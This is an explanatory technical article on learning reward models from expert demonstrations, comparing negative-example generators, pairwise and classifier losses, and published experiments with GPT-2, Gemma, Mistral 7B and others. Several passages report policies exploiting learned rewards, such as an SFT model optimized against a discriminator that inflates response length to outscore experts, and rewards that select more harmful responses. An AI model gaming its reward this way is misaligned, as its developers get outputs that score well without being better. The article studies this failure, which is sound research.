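# How Strong the Negative Examples Should Be When a Reward Model Is Learned from Demonstrations

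## How a reward is learned by comparing demonstrations with model outputs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of large language models use these scores mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher, and for best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Most reward models learn from preference labels, which people create by comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. A reward model can also learn from demonstrations alone. A demonstration is a response written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and treated as a good answer during training.

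Demonstrations alone give a reward model nothing to compare. The usual remedy is to sample a response to the same prompt from a language model, assume without checking that it is worse than the demonstration, and train the reward model to score the demonstration higher. The sampled response is called the negative, and the model that produced it is called the generator. The choice of generator matters a good deal. Poor negatives differ from demonstrations in many ways unrelated to quality, such as length or format. Very good negatives leave few differences to learn from, and some are better than the demonstration.

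### Why learn a reward without preference labels

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026). The resulting base model continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of each demonstration, token by token, and produces an SFT model. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. A preference dataset would add a worse reply, in which the student says he was busy and the professor will have to deal with it.

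SFT trains a model to copy the expert, but it yields no explicit objective that a developer could inspect, use to choose among responses, or optimize further (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*). Preference labels would supply one, but Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, object that the labels are noisy because both responses usually come from the same model, that continuous annotation is expensive, and that private data such as medical records often cannot go to outside annotators. Automatic checkers work for mathematics and code, but most tasks have no such rule-based signal (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). Hospitals and customer service departments do, however, already have records of what their experts wrote. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From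 Demonstrations to Rewards*, argue that such records implicitly contain preferences, because the expert chose that answer over others.

The 2026 tutorial notes that demonstrations typically cost more to collect than preference labels, so learning a reward from them saves money mainly where they already exist or a stronger model can write them cheaply. A more theoretical argument for learning a reward is also not fully settled. According to classical results on imitation, small errors compound, with a worst-case loss that grows with the square of the number of steps, and learning a reward avoids this. The tutorial repeats this argument but also cites recent work in which plain imitation did not deteriorate on long tasks.

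### Two losses, and where the contrast comes from

Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstration, y′ for the negative and r(x, y) for the score. The pairwise logistic loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that y beats y′ to σ(m), where the margin m is the score of y minus the score of y′. Training lowers the loss by raising the margin.

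The classifier loss treats responses one at a time. A discriminator D(x, y) estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration, and training minimizes

loss = −log D(x, y) − log( 1 − D(x, y′) ).

Sun and van der Schaar use the classifier's logit, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward. This is the number that the sigmoid σ turns into the probability D. Wiliński and colleagues use log D. Both rise with D, so best-of-N selection picks the same response with either reward. Reinforcement learning can behave differently with the two, because it depends on the size of score differences as well as their order.

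Pairing a demonstration with a sample imitates preference data, but it also has a theoretical basis in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior by assuming that the behavior does well under that reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a two-level problem. At the lower level, a policy (here, a language model that produces responses) maximizes its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model π₀. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the upper level, the reward is chosen so that the resulting policy assigns the highest possible likelihood to the demonstrations.

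The lower level has a known solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is then log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). The reward does not affect the π₀ term. The last term, log Z(x), equals the best value that any policy can reach at the lower level, divided by β: the maximum over policies of the expected r(x, y′)/β minus the KL divergence. Substituting this turns the whole problem into

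max over r, min over π, of the average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )/β + KL(π ‖ π₀),

with y from the expert and y′ from π. So two rewards appear, one on the demonstration and one on a sampled response, although the data held only demonstrations. The reason is Z(x). Raising the score of every response by the same amount raises Z(x) to match and gains nothing, so the reward can improve only by lifting demonstrations relative to what the policy would otherwise write.

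In this derivation the generator is the policy that is optimal for the current reward, so every reward update would require new negatives. Li and colleagues relaxed this when they trained an explicit reward, by going through the whole dataset before improving the policy. Other methods draw new negatives from successive versions of the model. Practitioners also pass the difference of rewards through log σ, because the plain difference can grow without bound. This again gives the pairwise logistic loss.

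Li and colleagues tested whether comparing demonstrations with model outputs adds anything to imitation. As demonstrations, they used only the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of paired replies judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out prompts, the SFT model assigned a higher probability to the rejected reply than to the preferred one. Both of their reward-learning methods favored the preferred reply, though neither used rejected replies in training.

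Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on the same closed-form policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for r gives β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The second term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO uses the first as an implicit reward in the pairwise logistic loss. When demonstrations are the preferred responses and samples are the rejected ones, we still have to choose which model generates the samples, as we do with an explicit reward model.

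### The ideal score is a ratio

Suppose the data were unlimited and the reward model could represent any function. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the demonstrator writes y, and ν(y|x) the probability that the generator does. A given response contributes −μ log D − ν log(1 − D) to the classifier loss, which is smallest at D = μ/(μ + ν). The logit of that D is

log μ(y|x) − log ν(y|x).

With the pairwise loss, the ideal score is also the log ratio log(μ/ν), plus a constant for each prompt. Given two responses a and b, one from each source, the odds that a is the demonstration are μ(a)ν(b) to μ(b)ν(a). The logarithm of those odds is the log ratio for a minus the log ratio for b. Wiliński and colleagues give both results, and *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) arrives at the same ratio for image generation.

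A response scores well when the demonstrator would write it much more often than the generator would, whether or not the difference reflects quality. Changing the generator therefore changes the reward, even if the demonstrations stay the same. Suppose the demonstrator checks its arithmetic in 60% of answers and opens with a stock phrase in 40%, while a base model checks in 5% and uses the phrase in 0.1%. With the base model as generator, and taking each habit separately, checking is worth ln 12, or about 2.5 points of reward, and the phrase is worth ln 400, or about 6.0. Now suppose the generator is an SFT model that uses the phrase as often as the demonstrator does and checks in 40% of answers. The phrase is now rightly worth nothing, but checking is worth only about 0.4. If the generator matched the demonstrator exactly, every response would get the same reward.

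A distant generator also makes the ratio harder for a classifier to estimate from finite samples. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that such estimates usually work when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) and are often severely wrong above that. Even in a one-dimensional toy problem, 10,000 samples were not enough. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two bell curves centered on m and −m (here m is a position, not the margin). The true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. But if the samples from the two curves don't overlap, a steeper line always fits them better, so the fitted slope grows without limit. Neither paper studies language, but text reaches such distances quickly. An average gap of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token response.

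### How much each pair teaches

The derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), and its magnitude, σ(−m), is the pair's weight in the reward model's gradient. This weight is 0.5 at m = 0, about 0.12 at m = 2, and about 0.0025 at m = 6, so about two hundred pairs with a margin of 6 have the same total weight as one pair with a margin of zero.

For an explicit reward model, *APLOT* (2025) finds that the training signal vanishes on easy pairs and stays strong on hard ones. The same happens in DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the weight of each pair in the gradient and notes that it starts at 0.5 for every pair, since the model has not yet moved from its reference. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that this weight shrinks exponentially at large margins, so hard pairs dominate the gradient. Easy negatives therefore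 contribute early in training but add almost nothing later.

As m falls below zero, the weight keeps rising and reaches 0.95 at m = −3, so the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly have the most influence on training. This helps correct the reward model's mistakes, but it does harm when the pair contains a false negative, a response that training treats as worse than the demonstration although it is as good or better. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues defends always preferring the demonstration on the assumption that expert data are of high quality. That assumption can fail. When Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on GPT-4's answers to prompts that test harmlessness, independent reward models scored the fine-tuned model's responses above GPT-4's. GPT-4 had refused or filtered some of the harmful test queries, so the comparison may partly reflect how those reward models score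 refusals, but it shows that a sample from a weaker model can outscore the demonstration.

### A worked example with two features

Take a reward model with a single input, a quality feature. In a share 1 − q of pairs the demonstration is better by one unit, and in the remaining share q the negative is better by one unit, so q is the share of false negatives. With weight b on quality, the margin is b in the correctly ordered pairs and −b in the false negatives. The average loss stops falling when the two groups pull equally hard:

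(1 − q) · σ(−b) = q · σ(b), which gives b = ln( (1 − q)/q ).

The fitted weight is 2.94 at q = 0.05, 0.41 at q = 0.4 (as with a generator nearly as good as the demonstrator), and zero at q = 0.5. At q = 0.05, each false negative has a weight of 0.95 and each correct pair 0.05, so the 5% of bad pairs exactly balance the other 95%.

Now add a surface feature, a property such as length, format or word choice that reveals who wrote a response without measuring its quality. Let it favor the demonstration by one unit in every pair, and give it weight a. The margins become a + b in correct pairs and a − b in false negatives. Raising a lowers the loss on every pair, whatever its current value, so a has no finite optimum. If both weights start at zero and follow the gradient, the two margins evolve separately, and at training time t they satisfy

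(a + b) + e^(a+b) = 1 + 2(1 − q)t and (a − b) + e^(a−b) = 1 + 2qt.

Solving these gives the following weights.

| Training time t | Surface weight, q = 0.05 | Quality weight, q = 0.05 | Surface weight, q = 0.4 | Quality weight, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 1.52 | 4.55 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 6.06 | 1.49 | 6.88 | 0.20 |
| Quality feature alone, fully trained | none | 2.94 | none | 0.41 |

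The surface weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of t. The quality weight settles at half the value it would have reached without the surface feature. The surface feature produces such large margins that little gradient remains. At q = 0.05 and t = 1,000, even a false negative has a weight of only 0.01, so mistakes about quality hardly affect the updates any more. Since a − b stays positive throughout, a worse response that has the surface feature always outscores a better one that lacks it.

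This is an instance of a general theorem. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, logistic training converges very slowly to the direction with the largest worst-case margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result and stresses that the weights grow without bound while their direction converges. In the example, that direction puts weight only on the surface feature, because any weight on quality lowers the margin of the false negatives.

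In practice, training stops early and usually penalizes large weights, so the weights stay finite, but features still compete. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features and a penalty on the weights, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one. In an accompanying experiment, shifting the data points slightly made one axis enough to separate two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units then relied only on that axis. Dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not make it use the other axis.

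Surface features can easily separate demonstrations from negatives almost perfectly, judging by *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a classifier identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Shuffling the words barely reduced the accuracy, so word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most texts.

The damage depends on what the reward model scores afterwards. If two candidate responses share the surface feature, it affects both scores equally, and the remaining weight on quality still ranks them correctly. The feature becomes a problem when it varies among candidates or when a policy can learn to produce it, and both are true of length. Wiliński and colleagues trained a discriminator on eight named features and found positive weights on length. When they held the discriminator fixed and optimized an SFT model against it, the average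 response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually scored the model's responses above the experts'.

### Strength, difficulty and style

Discussions of "strong" and "hard" negatives often confuse three quantities. One is the strength of a generator, which is the average quality of its responses over many prompts. It determines q in the worked example.

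How hard a negative is depends on the pair it belongs to and on the current state of the reward model. A negative is hard if its margin is small or negative and easy if its margin is large, and the same pair can go from hard to easy within an hour of training. Weak generators occasionally produce hard negatives. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples makes the negatives harder without changing the generator.

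Stylistic distance is how reliably surface features distinguish the generator's text from the demonstrator's. Sun and van der Schaar call it heterogeneity and plot it on a separate axis from quality. Another company's best chatbot may match the demonstrator in quality but still be recognizable by its vocabulary. If the demonstrator is told to answer carelessly, its answers could be weak but stylistically close to the demonstrations. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing texts that one model had produced under different sampling settings.

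Fine-tuning a generator on the demonstrations changes both its strength and its style, since it learns better answers and the expert's phrasing. If a reward model trained against the SFT model is better or worse than one trained against the base model, that comparison alone doesn't show which change was responsible. Selecting negatives by difficulty is also ambiguous, because a small margin may belong to a near miss, which is the most useful kind of negative for training, or to a false negative, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

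## GPT-4 demonstrations against an initial model and a fine-tuned model

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared two sources of negative examples for the same demonstrations, which GPT-4 wrote. They trained one reward model to score the demonstrations above responses from a small language model before fine-tuning (the initial model), and another to score them above responses from the same model after SFT. They expected both rewards to be poor, so they also trained a third reward model with no demonstrations in its data, using the SFT model's responses as positives and the initial model's as negatives. Their labels give the source of the negatives, then the source of the positives: Init-Demo, SFT-Demo and Init-SFT.

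### Why a fine-tuned generator might be worse

A discriminator can separate GPT-4's answers from GPT-2's by verb choice or response format, and its loss falls just as much as if it had detected quality. SFT brings the quality of the negatives closer to GPT-4's, but the researchers still saw the two sets of answers as the work of different models. An SFT-Demo discriminator then has fewer quality differences to use, and about as many differences that only show which model wrote the answer, so they expected it to be the most misleading. They expected Init-SFT to be the least misleading because one of its two sources is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

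This argument depends on what SFT changes. Sun and van der Schaar's diagram of quality and heterogeneity assumes, without measurement, that SFT moves the model only along the quality axis. If SFT teaches a model GPT-4's phrasing faster than GPT-4's judgment, the prediction reverses and the SFT model becomes the better generator of negative examples. This happened in the earlier arithmetic example, where SFT had completely taught the model the stock phrase.

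They also pointed out that the responses a developer wants to rank come from the SFT model. Init-SFT is the only one of the three that also takes its positives from that model.

### Setup and scores

Both tasks use prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 answered 42,700 of the 43,800 training prompts for the Helpful task. The Harmless task has 42,500 training prompts, but the content filter on GPT-4's API removed about 40% of them, presumably including many of the most harmful ones, which left 25,600 demonstrations.

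The initial model was GPT-2 for Harmless and Gemma 2B for Helpful. A fourth reward model, trained on the human preference labels that come with the dataset, served as a reference. Each of the four reward models selected the best of N responses from the SFT model to each held-out prompt, and a separate public reward model scored the selected responses. The SFT model was the same throughout, so any difference comes from the reward model. Responses were limited to 48 tokens for Harmless and 128 for Helpful, the average lengths of the demonstrations, so choosing longer answers could do little to raise the score.

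These are the results on Harmless. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the pick outscored a single response generated without random sampling.

| Reward model | Negatives | Positives | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | Initial model | SFT model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 0.805 |
| Human preferences | Rejected replies | Preferred replies | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 0.735 |
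| Init-Demo | Initial model | GPT-4 | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.193 |
| SFT-Demo | SFT model | GPT-4 | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 0.167 |

On the same scale the SFT model averaged 1.785 without any selection, and GPT-4's demonstrations averaged 1.704.

Both rewards trained on demonstrations got steadily worse as N grew. A reward model that had learned nothing would pick at random, so its score would stay flat. Among the SFT model's own responses, these two rewards instead tended to give higher scores to those that the public reward model rated more harmful. Init-SFT also had the highest scores and win rates on Helpful.

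SFT-Demo came last, as predicted, and trailed Init-Demo at every tabulated N. But the gap is small. At N = 50 it is 0.02, while the reported spreads are 0.06 and 0.08.

### GPT-4's verdicts

The authors then had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same response both times. Init-SFT's picks won 0.422 of the Harmless comparisons against picks made with the preference-trained reward and lost 0.227, with the rest tied. On Helpful they won 0.318 and lost 0.383. The authors conclude that the two rewards perform equally well. That understates Init-SFT's performance on Harmless and slightly overstates it on Helpful, where the deficit of 0.065 is about four times the uncertainty they report for each figure.

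Against a plain response from the SFT model, the responses picked by Init-SFT had a win rate of 0.677 on Harmless and 0.932 on Helpful. The preference-trained reward reached 0.943 on Helpful in the same test, so much of the gain there seems to be available to any reasonable reward that can choose among many samples. The number of samples used is unclear. The paper reports a KL divergence from the SFT model of about 10 nats, which would take some 60,000 responses per prompt by the usual formula for best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N. The largest N it mentions is 1,000, which gives 5.9 nats.

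All of these evaluators are learned models. The public reward models were built on GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B, the same families as the models under test, and may make the same errors. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, so it may have favored responses similar to its own. That would give Init-SFT, whose positive examples imitate GPT-4, an advantage over a reward model trained on human labels. GPT-4 also never judged responses chosen with Init-Demo or SFT-Demo, so the ranking of the three reward models depends on one public scorer per task.

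### Separating authorship from generator strength

Only the comparison between Init-Demo and SFT-Demo isolates the effect of the model that generates the negatives, since both variants use GPT-4's demonstrations as positives. Replacing the initial model with the stronger SFT model changed the Harmless score at N = 50 by 0.02. Init-Demo and Init-SFT differ only in their positives, and their scores differ by 1.00. Init-SFT, the winning variant, differs from SFT-Demo in both positives and negatives. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing the positives but provides little evidence about how strong the generator should be, except that a stronger one did not fix the reward.

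The paper's explanation for the gap is matching authorship, but false negatives probably contributed too. By the public scorer, the SFT model's Harmless responses were better on average than GPT-4's, so the typical SFT-Demo pair was in the wrong order. False negatives can't easily explain everything, though. Init-Demo failed almost as badly, although GPT-2 before fine-tuning was presumably worse than GPT-4. The selected responses also fell to about 1.3, well below the 1.7 of the demonstrations that the rewards were supposed to favor.

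A second possibility is a mismatch between training and use. SFT-Demo learned to give low scores to the kind of text it later had to rank, whereas Init-Demo had to rank text from a model absent from its training data. A classifier may do badly on unfamiliar text even if authorship played no part in its training. Sun and van der Schaar themselves warn in their 2025 survey that reward models trained on responses from outdated or mismatched models can perform worse. Having Init-Demo rank several GPT-4 responses to the same prompt could help distinguish the two explanations. The candidates would then match its positives, but its positives and negatives would still come from different models. If it ranked the responses well, the mismatch would be the more likely explanation.

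The way a developer uses the pairs matters too. Sun and van der Schaar also ran DPO on the Init-Demo pairs, with GPT-4's demonstrations as the preferred responses and the initial model's samples as the rejected ones. On both tasks this worked better than DPO on the human preference data, so the pairs did contain useful information about quality. A plausible reason for DPO's success is that a model trained directly on the pairs can learn GPT-4's style and strengths together, and the style does no harm. Best-of-N has to find small differences in quality among responses from one model, and a score dominated by style helps little with that.

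They found something similar with SPIN, a self-play method that starts from the SFT model and applies a DPO-style loss to demonstrations and the current model's own responses. Over three rounds on Harmless, it scored 1.753, 1.747 and 1.769, slightly below the SFT model's 1.785 but well above the 1.31 of SFT-Demo with best-of-50. They attribute the lack of progress to SPIN's objective, which always treats demonstrations as better than the model's responses, so training can at most reach the demonstrator's level. The SFT model was already above that level on Harmless.

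### How similar are the initial and fine-tuned models?

Sun and van der Schaar call the initial and SFT models homogeneous, but fine-tuning can make a model's text easy to recognize. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier distinguished the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B with 96.8% accuracy. Instruction tuning at that scale involves much more than one round of SFT on a few tens of thousands of answers, so the initial and SFT models in this experiment may be harder to tell apart. However, according to the same paper, a model trained on another model's text can inherit its idiosyncrasies, and the SFT model here is trained on GPT-4's answers.

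Init-SFT therefore removes only the surface features that SFT failed to teach. In the stock-phrase example, the SFT model used the phrase in 40% of answers and the base model in 0.1%. With SFT outputs as positives and base outputs as negatives, the phrase still adds ln 400, or about 6.0 points of reward, the same as with real demonstrations. Init-SFT does remove the part of GPT-4's style that the model can't reproduce, which may be large for GPT-2 and much smaller for a strong model.

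Cleaning up the text would match authorship more directly, but it is difficult. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* tested this on four instruction-tuned models of similar size, whose responses a classifier could tell apart with 96.3% accuracy. Telling the models to write one short paragraph lowered the accuracy to 93.0%, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%. The classifier still identified the source more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the responses.

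### What SFT outputs leave out

With SFT outputs as positives, the ideal score from the previous section becomes

log π_SFT(y|x) − log π₀(y|x),

where π₀ is the initial model. Both probabilities are known, so there is no need to train a classifier at all. Sun and van der Schaar tried this exact score on Harmless and it did slightly better than the trained Init-SFT model, with 2.38 against 2.33 at N = 50 and a win rate of 0.835 against 0.805. The disadvantage is memory, since the developer has to load two or three language models at once instead of adding a small scoring layer to one.

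The formula also explains how selection can surpass the demonstrator. The average of this score over a policy π equals

KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

so raising it moves the policy further from the initial model while keeping it close to the SFT model. In effect it continues in the direction in which SFT was already going. On Harmless that direction led from 1.785 to 2.33, far above GPT-4's 1.704.

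But the score reflects only what SFT changed. Suppose the demonstrator checks its arithmetic in 60% of answers, the SFT model in 40%, and the initial model in 5%. Checking then adds ln 12, or 2.5 points, to the score if the positive examples are real demonstrations, and ln 8, or 2.1 points, if they are SFT outputs, so little is lost. If SFT had left the rate at 5%, checking would add nothing with SFT outputs, even though the demonstrations show it clearly. SFT can also introduce errors. If the model had learned GPT-4's confident tone but not its knowledge, the reward would favor that tone, and best-of-N would select for it.

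This loss should be greatest when the demonstrator is much more capable than the model in training, which is also when demonstrations are most valuable. The experiment hardly tests that case. SFT alone matched GPT-4 on Harmless, where answers are short and fairly uniform. On Helpful, where answers vary more, SFT fell short of GPT-4, and Init-SFT lost narrowly to human preferences. This pattern fits the explanation, but the two tasks also used different models and scorers.

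### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on larger models. Sun and van der Schaar stopped at 2 billion parameters because of computing costs. Their 2025 survey covers learning from demonstrations again, but it neither extends the experiment nor recommends replacing the demonstrations. The survey's derivation and the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues both use demonstrations as positives, and several discriminators from 2026 are still trained on real references.

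Wiliński and colleagues kept real demonstrations but gave the discriminator only eight features of each response: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from Gemma 3 27B, the proportions of several topics, and length. The demonstrator was GPT-5.1 and the generator was a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, so the setup is close to Init-Demo on a much larger model. The discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random response from the generator 83% of the time for answers addressed to adults and 91% for answers addressed to children. Its picks from 16 candidates beat a random candidate in 58.2% of decided comparisons. The reward therefore favors better responses, but the gain is modest, which the researchers attribute partly to the similarity of the candidates.

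Wiliński and colleagues ran a related test, corresponding to SFT-Demo, on a 3-billion-parameter model. After SFT, the model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons. When they optimized it further against a fixed discriminator trained on demonstrations and the SFT model's responses, the figure dropped to 58.1%. Without length among the discriminator's features, the figure was 83.7%. One surface feature was enough to make a useful reward harmful, which supports Sun and van der Schaar's diagnosis. The result also suggests another remedy, which is to remove that feature and keep the demonstrations. The comparison with Sun and van der Schaar's experiment is not quite fair, though, because two of the eight features are judgments of quality by a larger model.

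The closest test of the authorship argument on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters uses DPO, which trains no explicit reward model. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then trained them on 10,000 safety prompts with different kinds of preference pairs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model itself wrote the rejected one. In another, the model wrote several responses, and a reward model chose the best and worst as the pair. They then measured how often the models gave a fully harmful answer to harmful requests from a standard test set.

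The rate was between 30% and 66%, depending on the model, when GPT-4o's responses were the preferred side. It was lower for each of the six models, between 1% and 29%, when both sides came from the model itself. The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated the two sides with hardly any overlap. The researchers also trained separate models on one kind of pair or the other, built from general-purpose prompts, and these models scored about the same on five general benchmarks.

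The pairs in the safety comparison differ in more than who wrote them, because a reward model ranked only the self-written ones. Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best and worst responses from a pool written by eleven models. The rates with these pairs were between 4% and 39%, again higher for every model than with self-written pairs. This makes authorship a more convincing explanation, although self-written responses are also closer to what the model would already produce.

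They could not find any one surface feature that was responsible. They tested pairs in which the preferred response came from the original dataset and the rejected one from the model. Matching the average lengths changed the rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting artifacts raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

Across all of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the safest models came from pairs that the linear classifier could separate moderately well. Safety got worse again when the classifier could barely separate the pairs, which they attribute to weak or contradictory differences between the two responses. Using the same author for both responses is therefore not enough if the better one is not recognizably better.

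## Negatives from an untuned base model: discriminative fine-tuning of Mistral 7B

In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) took all their negatives from an untuned base model, Mistral 7B, and compared several training losses on the same data. They trained no separate reward model. A response's score is based on the likelihood the language model assigns to it, so training the score also trains the model to generate responses. The results therefore measure how well the trained model answers test questions, not how well a reward ranks responses. A bad result can mean that the model learned the wrong thing from the negatives, or that the loss damaged the model during training.

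Guo and colleagues used the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, as demonstrations and discarded the losing responses. To produce negatives, they gave base Mistral 7B each prompt with the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant" and sampled up to 320 tokens. Training started from the same base model. They sampled all the negatives before training, so the negatives did not improve as the model did.

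### The log-sum-exp objective

Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), treats the demonstration as the correct class among all possible responses. With s(y, x) for the score and τ for a temperature, the probability of the correct class is

P(y|x) = exp( s(y, x)/τ ) / Σ exp( s(y′, x)/τ ),

where the sum runs over every possible text. Training raises this probability for the demonstrations. DFT uses s = log π(y|x) and estimates the sum from a few sampled negatives, dividing each one's term by the probability with which the base model generated it. A cheaper version, DFT2, skips that division and uses the log-likelihood per token as the score. With m negatives, its loss for one prompt is

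loss = τ · log( (1/m) Σ exp( ( s(y′, x) − s(y, x) )/τ ) ).

This is a log-sum-exp loss. Its gradient raises the demonstration's score with a weight of 1 and lowers the negatives' scores with weights that sum to 1. Each negative's weight is proportional to exp(s/τ), so most of the weight goes to the negatives to which the model currently assigns the highest likelihood. DPO and related methods instead average a pairwise loss over the negatives, which gives each one a weight of σ(−margin)/m.

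Suppose τ = 1 and there are four negatives, one hard with a margin of 1 and three easy with margins of 4. The table gives the weights under both losses for these margins and for the same margins all raised or lowered by 6.

| Margins (one negative, other three) | Loss | Weight on the one | Weight on each of the three | Weight on the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Log-sum-exp | 0.87 | 0.043 | 1 |
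| 1 and 4 | Averaged pairwise | 0.067 | 0.0045 | 0.081 |
| 7 and 10 | Log-sum-exp | 0.87 | 0.043 | 1 |
| 7 and 10 | Averaged pairwise | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| −5 and −2 | Log-sum-exp | 0.87 | 0.043 | 1 |
| −5 and −2 | Averaged pairwise | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

With the logistic loss, averaging does favor high-scoring negatives, although Guo and colleagues write that it does not. If one negative has a margin of 1 and the other three have margins of 4, the hard negative gets 83% of the weight on negatives under the averaged loss and 87% under log-sum-exp. The losses differ more when all four negatives outscore the demonstration, because the logistic weights are then nearly equal. They differ most when all four are easy. The averaged loss then has almost no gradient, even for the demonstration, while log-sum-exp still raises the demonstration's score at full strength.

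In the actual algorithm, the weight on the negatives can shrink. For each prompt, DFT keeps a running average u of the exponentiated scores, which starts at 1. Each update sets u to 15% of its old value plus 85% of w, the average for the current samples. The total weight on the negatives is then w/u. If the negatives are unlikely enough that w is 0.01, u is about 0.16 on the first update and the total weight drops to 0.06, while the demonstration keeps its weight of 1. DFT is therefore in effect SFT plus a push against the base model's responses that weakens as they become unlikely.

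DFT worked best with τ = 1. At that temperature, the sum over all texts is the sum of their probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the exact objective is identical to SFT's. Any difference between the two methods must come from estimating the sum with a few samples and a running average.

### Nine losses on the same data

The evaluation used seven tests. Five are multiple-choice: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. The other two, GSM8K and IFEval, require the model to write an answer. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions on matters such as length and format. SFT used only the demonstrations, and the other eight methods also used two negatives per demonstration.

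| Method | Loss | Five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Log-sum-exp on log-likelihood | 68.10 | 48.22 | 51.20 | 62.84 |
| DFT2 | Log-sum-exp on log-likelihood per token | 68.25 | 45.49 | 51.20 | 62.56 |
| ORPO | SFT loss plus a contrast between the odds of the two responses | 66.99 | 45.41 | 53.41 | 61.97 |
| SFT | Likelihood of the demonstration only | 67.50 | 45.26 | 49.72 | 61.79 |
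| SimPO-SFT | SimPO loss plus SFT loss | 66.95 | 42.53 | 43.62 | 60.13 |
| KTO | Separate terms for good and bad responses | 66.93 | 43.97 | 38.08 | 59.53 |
| SPIN | DPO loss, with the model's own responses as negatives | 67.10 | 46.02 | 23.11 | 57.80 |
| DPO-p | DPO plus a penalty if the demonstration becomes less likely than at the start | 67.10 | 40.48 | 25.32 | 57.33 |
| SimPO | Pairwise loss on log-likelihood per token | 67.67 | 2.58 | 18.85 | 51.40 |

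The multiple-choice averages are all within about a point and a half of one another. The failures are in GSM8K and IFEval, the two tests that require the model to write a response. IFEval alone accounts for 95% of SPIN's shortfall against SFT, and the two tests together account for all of SimPO's. GSM8K's scorer also requires the answer in a fixed format, so SimPO's score of 2.58 may reflect a loss of formatting as well as arithmetic ability.

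SPIN's 23.11 on IFEval is less than half of SFT's 49.72, but the base model probably had little instruction-following ability to lose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, measured untuned Mistral 7B at 23.63 on IFEval and 37.68 on GSM8K, though their different evaluation set-up makes the numbers only roughly comparable. It looks as though SPIN failed to teach instruction following, whereas SimPO destroyed the model's ability to produce a scorable answer to a math problem.

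The likelihood curves fit this. Under DFT, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations followed nearly the same path as under SFT, while the log-likelihood of the negatives fell. Under SimPO, the demonstrations became less likely during training. This can happen because the margin in SimPO's loss still grows when both likelihoods fall, as long as the negative's falls faster.

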